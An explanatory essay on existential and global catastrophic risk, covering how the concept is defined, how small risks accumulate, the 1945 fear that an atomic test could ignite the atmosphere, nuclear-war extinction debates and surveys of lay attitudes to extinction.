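# Existential risk: how people understand it, and how to decide which catastrophic risks to accept

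## What counts as an existential risk, and what it means to accept one

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of its potential. Writers on the subject usually mean nuclear war, engineered diseases, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence, as well as natural hazards such as asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its first formal definition in *Existential Risks* (2002), and a small research field has grown up since. Nobody can measure the total risk. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), Bostrom called estimates of 10 to 20% for this century fairly typical among people who had examined the question, and added that such figures rest heavily on subjective judgement.

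Scientists and governments have several times gone ahead with an activity that some informed people thought might cause a worldwide disaster, and at other times they have held back. Judging such a decision requires knowing what kind of loss was at stake, how likely it was given the evidence at the time, and who agreed to take the risk.

### From extinction to lost potential

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) identifies two problems with this definition. First, humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will stop being able to support life, so the concern should be premature extinction. Second, the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe if the species slowly evolves into another or is replaced by successors with the same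 capacity for thought and feeling. She therefore revises the definition to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth.

Even this leaves out some outcomes that look about as bad. A war or a pandemic might reduce the survivors to subsistence, and technological civilisation might never return. An oppressive world government might use advanced technology to stay in power forever. Climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing extinction any closer.

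In 2002 Bostrom sorted dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). He called a danger "existential" only if it was both global and terminal, meaning that the outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In a later paper he added that the extinction must be premature and that the lost potential must be for "desirable future development". He also used technological maturity as a reference point, which he defined as a state in which humanity has close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. Under his definition, a catastrophe is existential if humanity dies out before reaching that state, stagnates short of it forever, reaches it in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way, or reaches it in good order but later ruins its prospects.

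Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, dropped the reference to technology. He defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which can happen through extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia. "Humanity" is shorthand here, and Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's explanation that he does not mean to exclude other animals or the successors of *Homo sapiens*.

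The definition now depends on what "potential" means, and Greaves considers several readings. One is the value of the best future that is still possible. On this reading, a world dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, but has a 1% chance of falling, leaves humanity's potential intact, which is hard to believe. Another reading is how well things would go if humanity always took the best course. This excludes many of the scenarios that cause concern, because they are frightening on the assumption that people would not take the best course. The remaining reading is expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability.

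On her own preferred definition an existential catastrophe permanently destroys a large fraction of that expected value. If V is the value of the future, C the event in question and X the immediate, painless extinction of humanity, the event qualifies when

E(V) − E(V after C) > α × [E(V) − E(V after X)]

where α is the fraction that counts as large. Put the present outlook at 100 and immediate extinction at 0. The dictatorship with a 1% way out, if life under it is worth 5, leaves an expected value of about 6. It has destroyed 94% of the total and is existential on any sensible threshold. A collapse that leaves the outlook at 40 has destroyed 60%. It is existential if α is 50% and not if α is 90%, and Greaves regards both settings as reasonable. She thinks the vagueness is proper, because the concept itself is vague. It does mean that two careful analysts can agree on every fact about a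 collapse and still classify it differently.

"After C" also has to be interpreted carefully, and Greaves counts only what the event causes, not what it reveals. Citizens who discover that their dictatorship can never fall will expect a far worse future than they did the day before, but the discovery has done no damage.

Under an expected-value definition, whether an event is an existential catastrophe depends on the evidence available at the time. If the dictatorship unexpectedly fell after ten years, its arrival would still count as one. Greaves also allows for a definition based on actual results, under which it would not. People who must decide beforehand have only the evidence. Bostrom gives the example of an empty cave, which is unsafe for anyone who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. By the same reasoning, a danger that physicists later show to be impossible was still a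 risk for people who did not yet know that.

### Whose values set the standard

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to all definitions of this kind. Each one measures catastrophe by the value the future would have held, so it depends on the ethics of whoever does the measuring. They find three commitments in the field's founding texts: that there is value in moving beyond present human biology, that more happy lives make a better world no matter who lives them, and that effects on the far future can decide what people ought to do now. Their best example is a humanity that lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's classification, this is permanent stagnation and belongs in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would see the two as comparable.

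They also cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. This is weaker evidence than the example, because philosophers are not the public and a person can care about the distant future for non-consequentialist reasons. Bostrom mentions several, including a duty to pass on what earlier generations built.

Ord leaves open what humanity's "potential" is. He thinks humanity should first reach safety and then take its time to work that out. Cremer and Kemp reply that humanity cannot follow this order, because knowing which dangers to remove requires already knowing which futures would be bad, and at least for dystopias that requires a value judgement.

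The defence that nobody can do without such a judgement shows that some standard is necessary, but it doesn't support technological maturity in particular. Bostrom describes a risk as a prospect that someone evaluates negatively, so its seriousness depends on a standard, which the analyst has to specify. Even a plain count of deaths is a standard, because it gives every death equal weight and ignores everything else. Cremer and Kemp concede that risk analysis will always be partly value-laden.

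The objection is therefore strongest where standards disagree. Most moral views condemn human extinction, though for different reasons, but they disagree about stagnation and about a comfortable life under permanent unfree government. A single probability for "existential catastrophe" hides this disagreement. Cremer and Kemp report that newspapers have repeatedly presented Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential catastrophe as a one-in-six chance of extinction. They would rather study the probability of global catastrophe and of extinction separately from the ethics of either, which would at least let readers distinguish factual claims from value judgments.

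### Existential and global catastrophic risks

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a world scale, from which recovery may be possible. Some definitions set the threshold at the death of about a tenth of humanity, and most would include the Black Death. Every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk, but few global catastrophes would be existential. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 paper, explains that to end the species, a disaster would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments people inhabit and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. A collapse without extinction would be existential only if it were permanent. Bostrom expects that people would eventually rebuild civilisation even after a complete collapse, so anyone who calls a collapse permanent needs to explain why recovery would fail.

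For people who care chiefly about the long future, it matters enormously whether anyone survives. The philosopher Derek Parfit made the point by comparing a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. Others find this emphasis offensive. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom set the bar needlessly high and so demoted mass violence on a planetary scale to a lesser category. Bostrom had warned that calling a risk endurable does not mean it is acceptable or minor, and wrote that a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years would be endurable and extremely horrible. But the critics had some basis for objecting to his tone, since in the same paper he described history's worst catastrophes as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

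Cremer and Kemp raise the more practical difficulty that nobody knows enough about how societies fail to say which catastrophes humanity would recover from. Even a moderate volcanic eruption can do enormous harm if it strikes where critical infrastructure is weak. They would ask how much a hazard adds to the probability of extinction, given the state of the world at the time, rather than whether it "is" existential. Their question is better for a decision-maker because it covers both the people an event kills and what the event makes more likely afterwards.

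### Counting a risk

The expected deaths from an event are its probability multiplied by the number of people it would kill. If an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone in a world of eight billion, the expected deaths are 8,000, even though the experiment would kill either everyone or no one. This figure is useful for comparing the experiment with other dangers, but it counts only people now alive. Whether to include future generations is a separate choice that greatly affects the result, because Bostrom's most cautious estimate of the lives still to come is 10^16.

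Expected deaths can also be the same for a risk to individuals and a risk to a whole population. Suppose two dangers each give every person on Earth a one-in-a-million chance of dying this year. In the first, the deaths are independent of each other, like deaths from a rare accident, so about 8,000 people will almost certainly die. The second is a single event that will kill either everyone or no one. Each person's risk and the expected deaths are the same in both cases, but only the single event can end humanity. Safety rules often limit the risk to any one person, and such a limit would treat the two dangers alike.

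Time makes small risks large. If an event has probability p in any one year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance of avoiding disaster all n times. At 1% a year, the risk is about 10% over a decade and 63% over a century; at 0.1% a year, it is 9.5% over a century. The same formula applies to n repetitions of an experiment, or to n laboratories that each run the same independent risk. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), a research centre at Oxford, used this reasoning to explain why governments should care about disasters that are improbable in any given year.

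The formula applies only when the yearly risk is known. If 1% is the average of two equally likely possibilities, no danger at all and a danger of 2% a year, the risk over a century is about 43%, because no risk accumulates in the harmless case.

### What humanity's long survival shows

People sometimes argue that because humanity has lasted this long, it will last a good while yet. The argument is sound for natural dangers, and Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) quantify it in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. If the yearly rate of extinction is a constant μ, the probability of surviving for t years is e^(−μt), the continuous version of the formula above. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. With a yearly risk of one in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million, so they consider higher rates almost ruled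 out. With a yearly risk of one in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, and they consider the true rate likely to be below that. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the same one-in-ten standard gives a yearly risk of one in 870,000.

These are upper limits, so the true rate may be far lower. The method covers every natural hazard at once, including those nobody has thought of.

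Survivorship bias may affect this reasoning, because only a species that has survived can look back on its survival. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues answer that in a very dangerous world, the few species to develop science would do so quickly and look back on a short history, so a long history is still informative. In their basic model, correcting for this bias raises the strictest limit by a factor of about 1.2 and the looser ones by a factor of less than two. Their answer fails if intelligent observers always need close to 200,000 years to appear, because any observers would then find a record of that length, however dangerous the world. The researchers think such a fixed timetable is implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, which suggests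 that development could have happened much faster than it did.

The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over that whole period. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945. Using the same formula and one-in-ten standard with 81 years of survival, we can rule out only yearly extinction rates above about 2.8%, which would amount to a 94% chance of extinction over a century. Survival since 1945 is therefore compatible with almost any serious estimate of the danger. Modern conditions can also worsen a natural hazard, as when air travel spreads a disease that would once have stayed local. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones, but admit that assessing the human-made risks relies far more on speculation.

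### Accepting a risk

Accepting a risk means going ahead with an activity, or leaving a danger in place, while knowing that some risk remains. Several other attitudes can lead to the same behavior, and accounts of past decisions often don't distinguish between them.

A town council accepts a risk if it reads the safety study for a chemical plant, learns that a small chance of a lethal leak will remain whatever the engineers do, and licenses the plant because it wants the jobs. It tolerates the risk if it would rather close an existing plant but cannot afford to, so it lets the plant run for now, inspects it every year and demands improvements. Nuclear regulators have built numerical limits around this idea of toleration. The council ignores the risk if nobody opens the study, even if the plant runs exactly as it would have with a licence and a vote. People downstream who were never told about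 the plant face the same danger as the townspeople, but their staying there is not evidence that they consent to it.

When a risk threatens all of humanity, almost everyone bears it without having chosen it. Nobody can opt out of a worldwide catastrophe the way a patient can refuse an operation, and future generations cannot be consulted. A government or laboratory that "accepts" such a risk also imposes it on everyone else. Cremer and Kemp make this point against Ord's hope that "we" might steer humanity to safety. They argue that some people will think a risk worth taking when others find it unacceptable, and someone has to choose between those views.

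Refusing one risk can leave another in place. For example, someone who sees humanity's future in overcoming its biological limits considers slower technological progress a danger, though others think the danger lies in speeding it up. The people who live with the remaining risk may have had no more say in the decision than those who would have lived with the one that was refused.

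## The first atomic test and the fear of igniting the atmosphere

On 16 July 1945, scientists of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, exploded the first one in the New Mexico desert in a test called Trinity. Three years earlier, some of them had asked whether such an explosion could start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the world. This seems to be the first time physicists seriously considered whether their own work might end life on Earth, according to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003).

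### Teller's question

In 1942, at a small meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Teller was already thinking about a different weapon, in which the heat of a fission bomb would make light nuclei join together, a process called fusion that also releases energy. He wondered whether a fission bomb that could ignite a tank of deuterium (heavy hydrogen) could also ignite the nitrogen in the air.

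J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed and took a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, a leading authority on fusion, worked on the problem. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints a 1991 interview in which Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". By his account, Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

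*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates Oppenheimer's trip to the summer of 1942, while Philip Ball's Nautilus article *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives July 1943. The earlier date fits better with Bethe's memory that Oppenheimer went as soon as Teller had spoken. Compton later wrote that he and Oppenheimer had decided they needed further experiments to rule out a runaway reaction. Before the test, nobody measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

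### Why the air does not burn

Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged, so they repel each other. They can fuse only if they collide fast enough to overcome the repulsion, or if they "tunnel" through it, which quantum mechanics allows with a small probability. Particles move faster in a hotter gas, so fusion becomes more frequent as the temperature rises. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, releasing up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. Physicists also measure temperature in MeV, and 1 MeV corresponds to about 12 billion degrees.

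The new nuclei fly off and heat the nuclei around them. If nothing else happened, a hot enough patch of air would burn outwards. But the hot nuclei also pass energy to electrons, and electrons give off X-rays when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation carries it away. Physicists at Los Alamos expressed this as a "safety factor":

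S = rate of energy loss by radiation ÷ rate of energy gain from fusion

If S is above 1, the heated air cools and the reaction dies out. If S is below 1, the reaction feeds itself.

The same competition takes place in the Sun, but the Sun keeps burning. Bethe (1946) explained the difference in an article for the public. Radiation takes a very long time to escape the Sun, but a bomb heats only a small volume, and radiation leaves it almost at once. A bomb also has to heat its own firing mechanism and other inert parts, which weigh many times more than the nuclear explosive. Bethe put the temperature of the surrounding air at about a million degrees, compared with 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star.

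He also considered that this estimate might be wrong because a theorist could overlook a resonance, a particular energy at which nuclei react far more readily. Bethe replied that even the strongest possible resonance would leave the reaction many powers of ten too weak to sustain itself.

### The 1946 report and its margin

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the full calculation in a classified Los Alamos report, LA-602, titled "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs". They had no measurements of the cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another, so they assumed a value based on the physical size of the nucleus. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, calls this value crude but probably a reliable upper limit, so it would have overstated the danger.

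Even so, S stayed above 1 at every temperature. But it fell as the temperature rose, reaching about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, where fusion would replace about 60% of the energy lost to radiation. The report called this decline "disquieting".

A factor of 1.6 is a thin margin for a calculation without experimental support. But 10 MeV is more than 100 billion degrees, about 100,000 times the temperature Bethe gave for the air around a bomb. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the physicists' view that a dangerous bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. In a fireball that large, escaping X-rays would also draw energy from the hot electrons, adding to the losses. An error in the fusion estimate would therefore have been dangerous only if a bomb could also reach temperatures far higher than its designers expected.

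"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" left open a "distant" chance that a reaction might spread in a more complicated way than the one it analysed. It added that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. The paper called further work highly desirable because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

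The estimates of energy loss had better evidence behind them than the estimate of energy gain. Wiescher describes wartime accelerator experiments at the University of Notre Dame that supported the estimates of energy loss. The estimate of energy gain had no experimental support until the 1950s, when Alexander Zucker and others at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured nitrogen fusion and found it less likely than the report assumed.

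Theorists also kept checking. In a comment included in Horgan (2023), *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, the historian Alex Wellerstein says that Gregory Breit's group reworked the problem in 1951 at Teller's request, before the first hydrogen bomb test, and reached essentially the same conclusion. In the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory found that even the oceans would burn only if they held about twenty times as much deuterium as they do, and then only with an impossibly large bomb.

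Popular accounts often misdate the report. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) puts it about six months before Trinity, which would make it the study that cleared the test. An announcement from the Institute of Physics, Polish Academy of Sciences, dates it to April 1946, and other references date it to August. Either way, it came at least eight months after the explosion. Bethe remembered that Konopinski's work had settled the matter before the test, and he may well be right, but a report from 1946 cannot show what the scientists had worked out by July 1945. Nautilus dates the report's declassification to 1973, while Wiescher and Langanke date it to 1979.

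### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an article in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday supplement, about a conversation with Compton. She reported that he would have stopped the project if calculations had shown that the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million. She wrote that the calculated chance was "slightly less". With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million would mean roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

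Later writers garbled the figure. Both of Horgan's articles give it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. The radiation physicist H. C. Dudley, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975, treated the figure as the probability of disaster. Buck had made claims about both the limit Compton set and the result of a calculation, and the second claim is much harder to believe. Kent points out that the 1946 report contains no probability of catastrophe and nothing from which to derive one. The safety factor compares two rates of energy flow, so a value of 1.6 cannot be converted into a probability.

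Bethe rejected the figure. In his reply to Dudley, he wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. When Kent asked him about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and said it was far too large.

The first explanation blames Buck and the second blames Compton. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because Compton apparently never corrected Buck. Ball is more doubtful about the interview, because many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. The figure may record what one senior scientist thought acceptable, but it is not evidence of how likely ignition was. Kent uses it as a record of what was thought acceptable in his work on acceptable risk, which is discussed with the particle colliders below.

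Even as a limit, it is hard to reconcile with Compton's other views. Buck also quoted him as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, which, taken literally, rules out any such risk. Germany surrendered in May 1945, before the test, so anyone who had accepted a small chance of extinction for fear of a German bomb had good reason to reconsider. The war against Japan continued, and *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) describes a test timetable set partly by President Truman's coming negotiations with Stalin.

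Bethe had earlier been less absolute. According to Time magazine, he told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Wellerstein suspects that by 1991 Bethe was tired of the subject and played down how much concern there had been in 1945. Wiescher and Langanke go further and argue that, without measurements of nitrogen fusion, nobody could have called ignition impossible at the time.

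Bethe was right that ignition is not a random event that happens in three out of every million tests. But like the person outside Bostrom's cave, the people deciding whether to go ahead had only their evidence, and there was some chance that their calculation was wrong. The debate over particle colliders later led to a formal treatment of this kind of error.

### A decision among insiders

In Bethe's account, the question went from Teller to Oppenheimer and then to Compton. Compton never saw Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones, so he remained worried after the theorists had stopped. If he did set a limit, he did so without having read the analysis meant to show whether the project met it.

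The people who assessed the risk of igniting the atmosphere were also building the bomb. They were exceptionally well qualified, and they had every reason to get the physics right because they would have died with everyone else if the atmosphere had ignited. Bethe said that at the test he worried only that the bomb might not go off. Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite, which Bethe understood as a joke to relieve the tension.

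The public had no say in any of this. Carr describes how officials prepared two false press releases blaming an explosion at an ammunition dump. One was for use if they had to evacuate people nearby. The planners took the local danger seriously enough to keep a detachment of 144 soldiers ready to move residents away from radioactive fallout, but they hid the cause of the danger from those residents.

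A public debate would have revealed the bomb's existence during the war. But the project's leaders could have asked physicists with security clearance who were not designing the bomb to review the calculation, and they could have written down in advance what risk they would accept. The insiders were right that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but if they had overlooked something, nobody outside the group could have noticed.

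Some of the reasoning became public fairly quickly. Bethe began his March 1946 article by noting how much public discussion there had already been, so Ball is wrong that few people knew of the fear before 1959. But the report's thin safety margin and the doubts recorded in it remained secret. The admiral in charge of that year's Pacific tests told the public flatly that the bomb would not start a chain reaction in the water. Even Zucker, who later measured nitrogen fusion at Oak Ridge, said that for security reasons nobody told him directly why the government wanted the data.

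In Germany, a version of the question reached Hitler. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not tell him for certain whether a chain reaction would stop, and that Hitler disliked the idea that it might not. Ball attributes Germany's failure to pursue a bomb seriously to its scientists' doubts that they could finish one in time to affect the war, and says the fear of a runaway reaction had little to do with it.

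### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. A caption in *1950* (2025), a reprinted essay by Bethe, gives the expected yield as 6 megatons (6 million tons of TNT) and the actual yield as 15, two and a half times as much. A 1954 article, reprinted by the Future of Life Institute as *Experiment in Annihilation*, cites press figures of 4 to 6 megatons expected and about 14 produced.

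The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. They knew lithium-6 would produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily, but expected lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing. The explosion's fast neutrons split lithium-7 too, which produced more tritium and gave the bomb much more fuel than planned.

Bravo weakens any argument that ignition must have been impossible because such capable physicists said so. Physicists from the same weapons programme left an important reaction out of the Bravo forecast. An error of that size in the ignition calculation would have reduced a safety factor of 1.6 to below 1.

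This does not mean that Trinity came close to disaster. The factor of 1.6 applied only at temperatures that no bomb could produce in the air. Bravo's designers were also trying to predict the yield, so their errors could go in either direction, whereas "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calculated an upper limit, using assumptions chosen to exaggerate the danger. Later measurements at Oak Ridge showed that it had overestimated nitrogen fusion. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, more than three times as powerful as Bravo, and the air did not ignite.

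Wiescher and Langanke note that the ignition report left out the reaction in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. This reaction had no bearing on whether the atmosphere could burn, but by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere.

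## Nuclear war and the idea of human extinction

Nuclear war was probably the first danger that made large numbers of people think humanity might end itself, but the idea of human extinction is older. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) dates the secular version of the idea to the Enlightenment, when writers began to ask whether the human species could end and whether that would be bad. Nuclear weapons made extinction a lasting concern for governments.

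### From destroyed cities to extinction

In 1954 radioactive dust from the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Until then, most people had thought of nuclear war as the destruction of cities. On 23 December that year the philosopher Bertrand Russell warned in a BBC talk, "Man's Peril", that it could end the human race. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* calls the talk his most celebrated broadcast. Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists signed *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), which was published seven months after the talk.

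The signatories distinguished the destruction of cities from human extinction. If everyone in London, New York and Moscow died, they wrote, the world might recover within a few centuries. But fallout could spread much further than the blast, and they feared that a war with many hydrogen bombs would kill everyone, most of them slowly. They said that the best-informed people thought extinction possible and that nobody could rule it out.

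The manifesto's evidence was thin. It relied on the authority of experts and gave no estimate of how many bombs it would take to cause human extinction or how much radiation people could survive. The signatories were clearer about what nations should do. They thought a ban on hydrogen bombs would be a useful first step but would not hold once a war began, so nations would have to give up war.

In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the journalist Jonathan Schell argued that people should treat even a small chance of human extinction as if it were a certainty. Extinction would kill everyone alive and also prevent all later generations from existing. Schell treated the second loss as infinite, and any nonzero fraction of an infinite loss is still infinite. But this reasoning applies to every policy that carries some chance of extinction. If disarmament could conceivably lead to a war that ends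 humanity, its expected loss is infinite too, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one policy over another.

In 1983 a group of scientists that included the astronomer Carl Sagan described another way a nuclear war might kill people far from the fighting. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and cool the Earth for several years. Harvests would fail even in countries that took no part in the war. This became known as nuclear winter. In a companion paper, a group of biologists wrote that they could not rule out human extinction.

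Within thirty years, the main reason for fearing extinction from nuclear war had changed from fallout to smoke. Nobody had studied the smoke before the 1980s, and a large war could kill in several ways at once, so the change need not mean that people were looking for new support for a conclusion they already held, as a sceptic might suspect.

### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He thought that going from 99% to 100% would be a greater loss than going from peace to 99%, and he predicted that most people would disagree.

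In a world of eight billion, a war that killed 99% of people would kill 7.92 billion, and killing the survivors would add 80 million deaths. If only people now alive count, the step from peace to 99% is 99 times worse than the step from 99% to 100%. Parfit thought the second step was worse because survivors could rebuild, so the last 80 million deaths would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. Bostrom's cautious figure of 10^16 future lives is more than a million times greater than 7.92 billion. Parfit's answer therefore depends on counting the absence of future people as a loss, and on the survivors of a 99% war being able to recover.

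Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested his prediction in a series of surveys with about 2,500 people. They replaced nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and "peace" with "no catastrophe" because peace has pleasant associations of its own. They also lowered the death toll in the middle case from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% dead and everyone dead. The researchers counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

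Participants saw one of five versions of the question. The table gives the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 100% of people die | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| 80% or 100% of zebras die | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| 80% or 100% of people become sterile | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
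| People die, with a reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants have a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit's prediction was right about most people. The result is stronger than it looks, because lowering the death toll from 99% to 80% worked against his prediction in two ways. The step to extinction then kills 20% of humanity instead of 1%, and the survivors have a better chance of rebuilding.

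The other versions suggest why people answer as they do. When the victims were zebras, or when nobody died but people could no longer have children, participants had less immediate suffering to think about, and more of them found extinction uniquely bad, though the change for sterilisation was not statistically significant in the American sample. Reminding participants that a surviving humanity could have a long future had a larger effect. When that future was described as wonderful, most participants found extinction uniquely bad.

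Some participants never reached the second question because they gave a different ranking. Including them lowers the British shares to 19% for the plain question, 39% with the reminder and 67% with the wonderful future, but the pattern remains.

Schubert concludes that ordinary views about extinction are fairly unstable. He and his colleagues also suggest that people might come to agree with Parfit if they thought harder, since those who did well on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. I would not give that suggestion much weight, because the correlation was modest and the reminder directed people's attention to one consideration. A reminder about the pain of the dying might have moved answers the other way.

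The newest study found similar inconsistency. Coleman and colleagues asked Americans and Chinese how bad and how likely extinction was and how much priority preventing it deserved, though they did not repeat Parfit's comparison. Between 66% and 70% in each sample said extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, and 7% to 9% said it would be good. The median estimate of its probability this century was 5% in the United States and 15% in China. When asked only about extinction, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another American sample ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

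Participants also said how likely extinction would have to be before it should be the top priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. In one experiment, some participants first answered the same question about a danger to a city of a million people. Their median threshold for human extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the other participants, but they did not give extinction higher priority over other issues than the others did. A short course in expected value didn't change priorities either. People don't seem to set these priorities by multiplying a probability by a loss, so asking about only one of the two in a survey reveals little about which risks they would accept.

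### Deterrence as a risk accepted by default

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, grants that deterrence makes it hard to imagine anyone rationally deciding to start a nuclear war. But deterrence works only if the threat is believable, which requires keeping some weapons ready for use. It therefore always carries some risk that people will use them by accident, without authority, or because they have misread a crisis.

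Leaders have sometimes raised the risk of nuclear war on purpose, and so a few people have accepted that risk on behalf of everyone. According to Bunn, President Kennedy chose an option during the Berlin crisis of 1961 that would "visibly increase the risk of nuclear war". A year later, in the Cuban missile crisis, he guessed that the chance of nuclear war was one in three.

Between crises, governments usually make no such decision. They replace old missiles or let a treaty lapse, and the overall danger results from many choices of this kind. It continues without any agreement to keep it, and every nuclear-armed state would have to agree to remove it. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) describes the United States, Russia and China all seeking to upgrade their arsenals without new restraints.

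The clearest evidence that governments accept the risk by default comes from a survey of experts. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) questioned 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median expert thought that six measures would together halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The two most popular were a secure communications network for the leaders of nuclear-armed states and "failsafe reviews", in which each state looks for ways its own weapons might be used by mistake. The experts gave each of these two only a 15% chance of adoption.

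Supporters of deterrence answer that the nuclear danger has to be compared with the wars that nuclear weapons prevent. There has been no world war since 1945, and they give deterrence much of the credit. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) tests whether the long peace needs this kind of explanation by simulating wars as if the underlying risk had stayed constant from 1823 to 2003. Most of the simulated histories contained a peace at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940, so the real one could easily be due to chance.

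This does not show that deterrence failed, because a real fall in the risk of war would be hard to detect over so few decades. The same model gives a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. Nuclear weapons may have saved tens of millions of lives if they have lowered that chance, but if they haven't, the next war of that size could be a nuclear one.

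### What 81 years without nuclear use can show

The last use of a nuclear weapon in war was at Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. Suppose that the chance of another use has been the same every year, p, and that the years are independent. The probability of 81 quiet years is then (1 − p)^81. A common statistical standard rejects values of p that would have made the record less than 5% likely, which gives the limit

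(1 − p)^81 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3.6%

The rule of three, a shortcut, gives almost the same answer. If an event has not happened in n trials, the upper limit on its probability per trial is about 3/n, and 3/81 is 3.7%. The earlier figure of 2.8% for extinction used the same record but a looser standard of one in ten.

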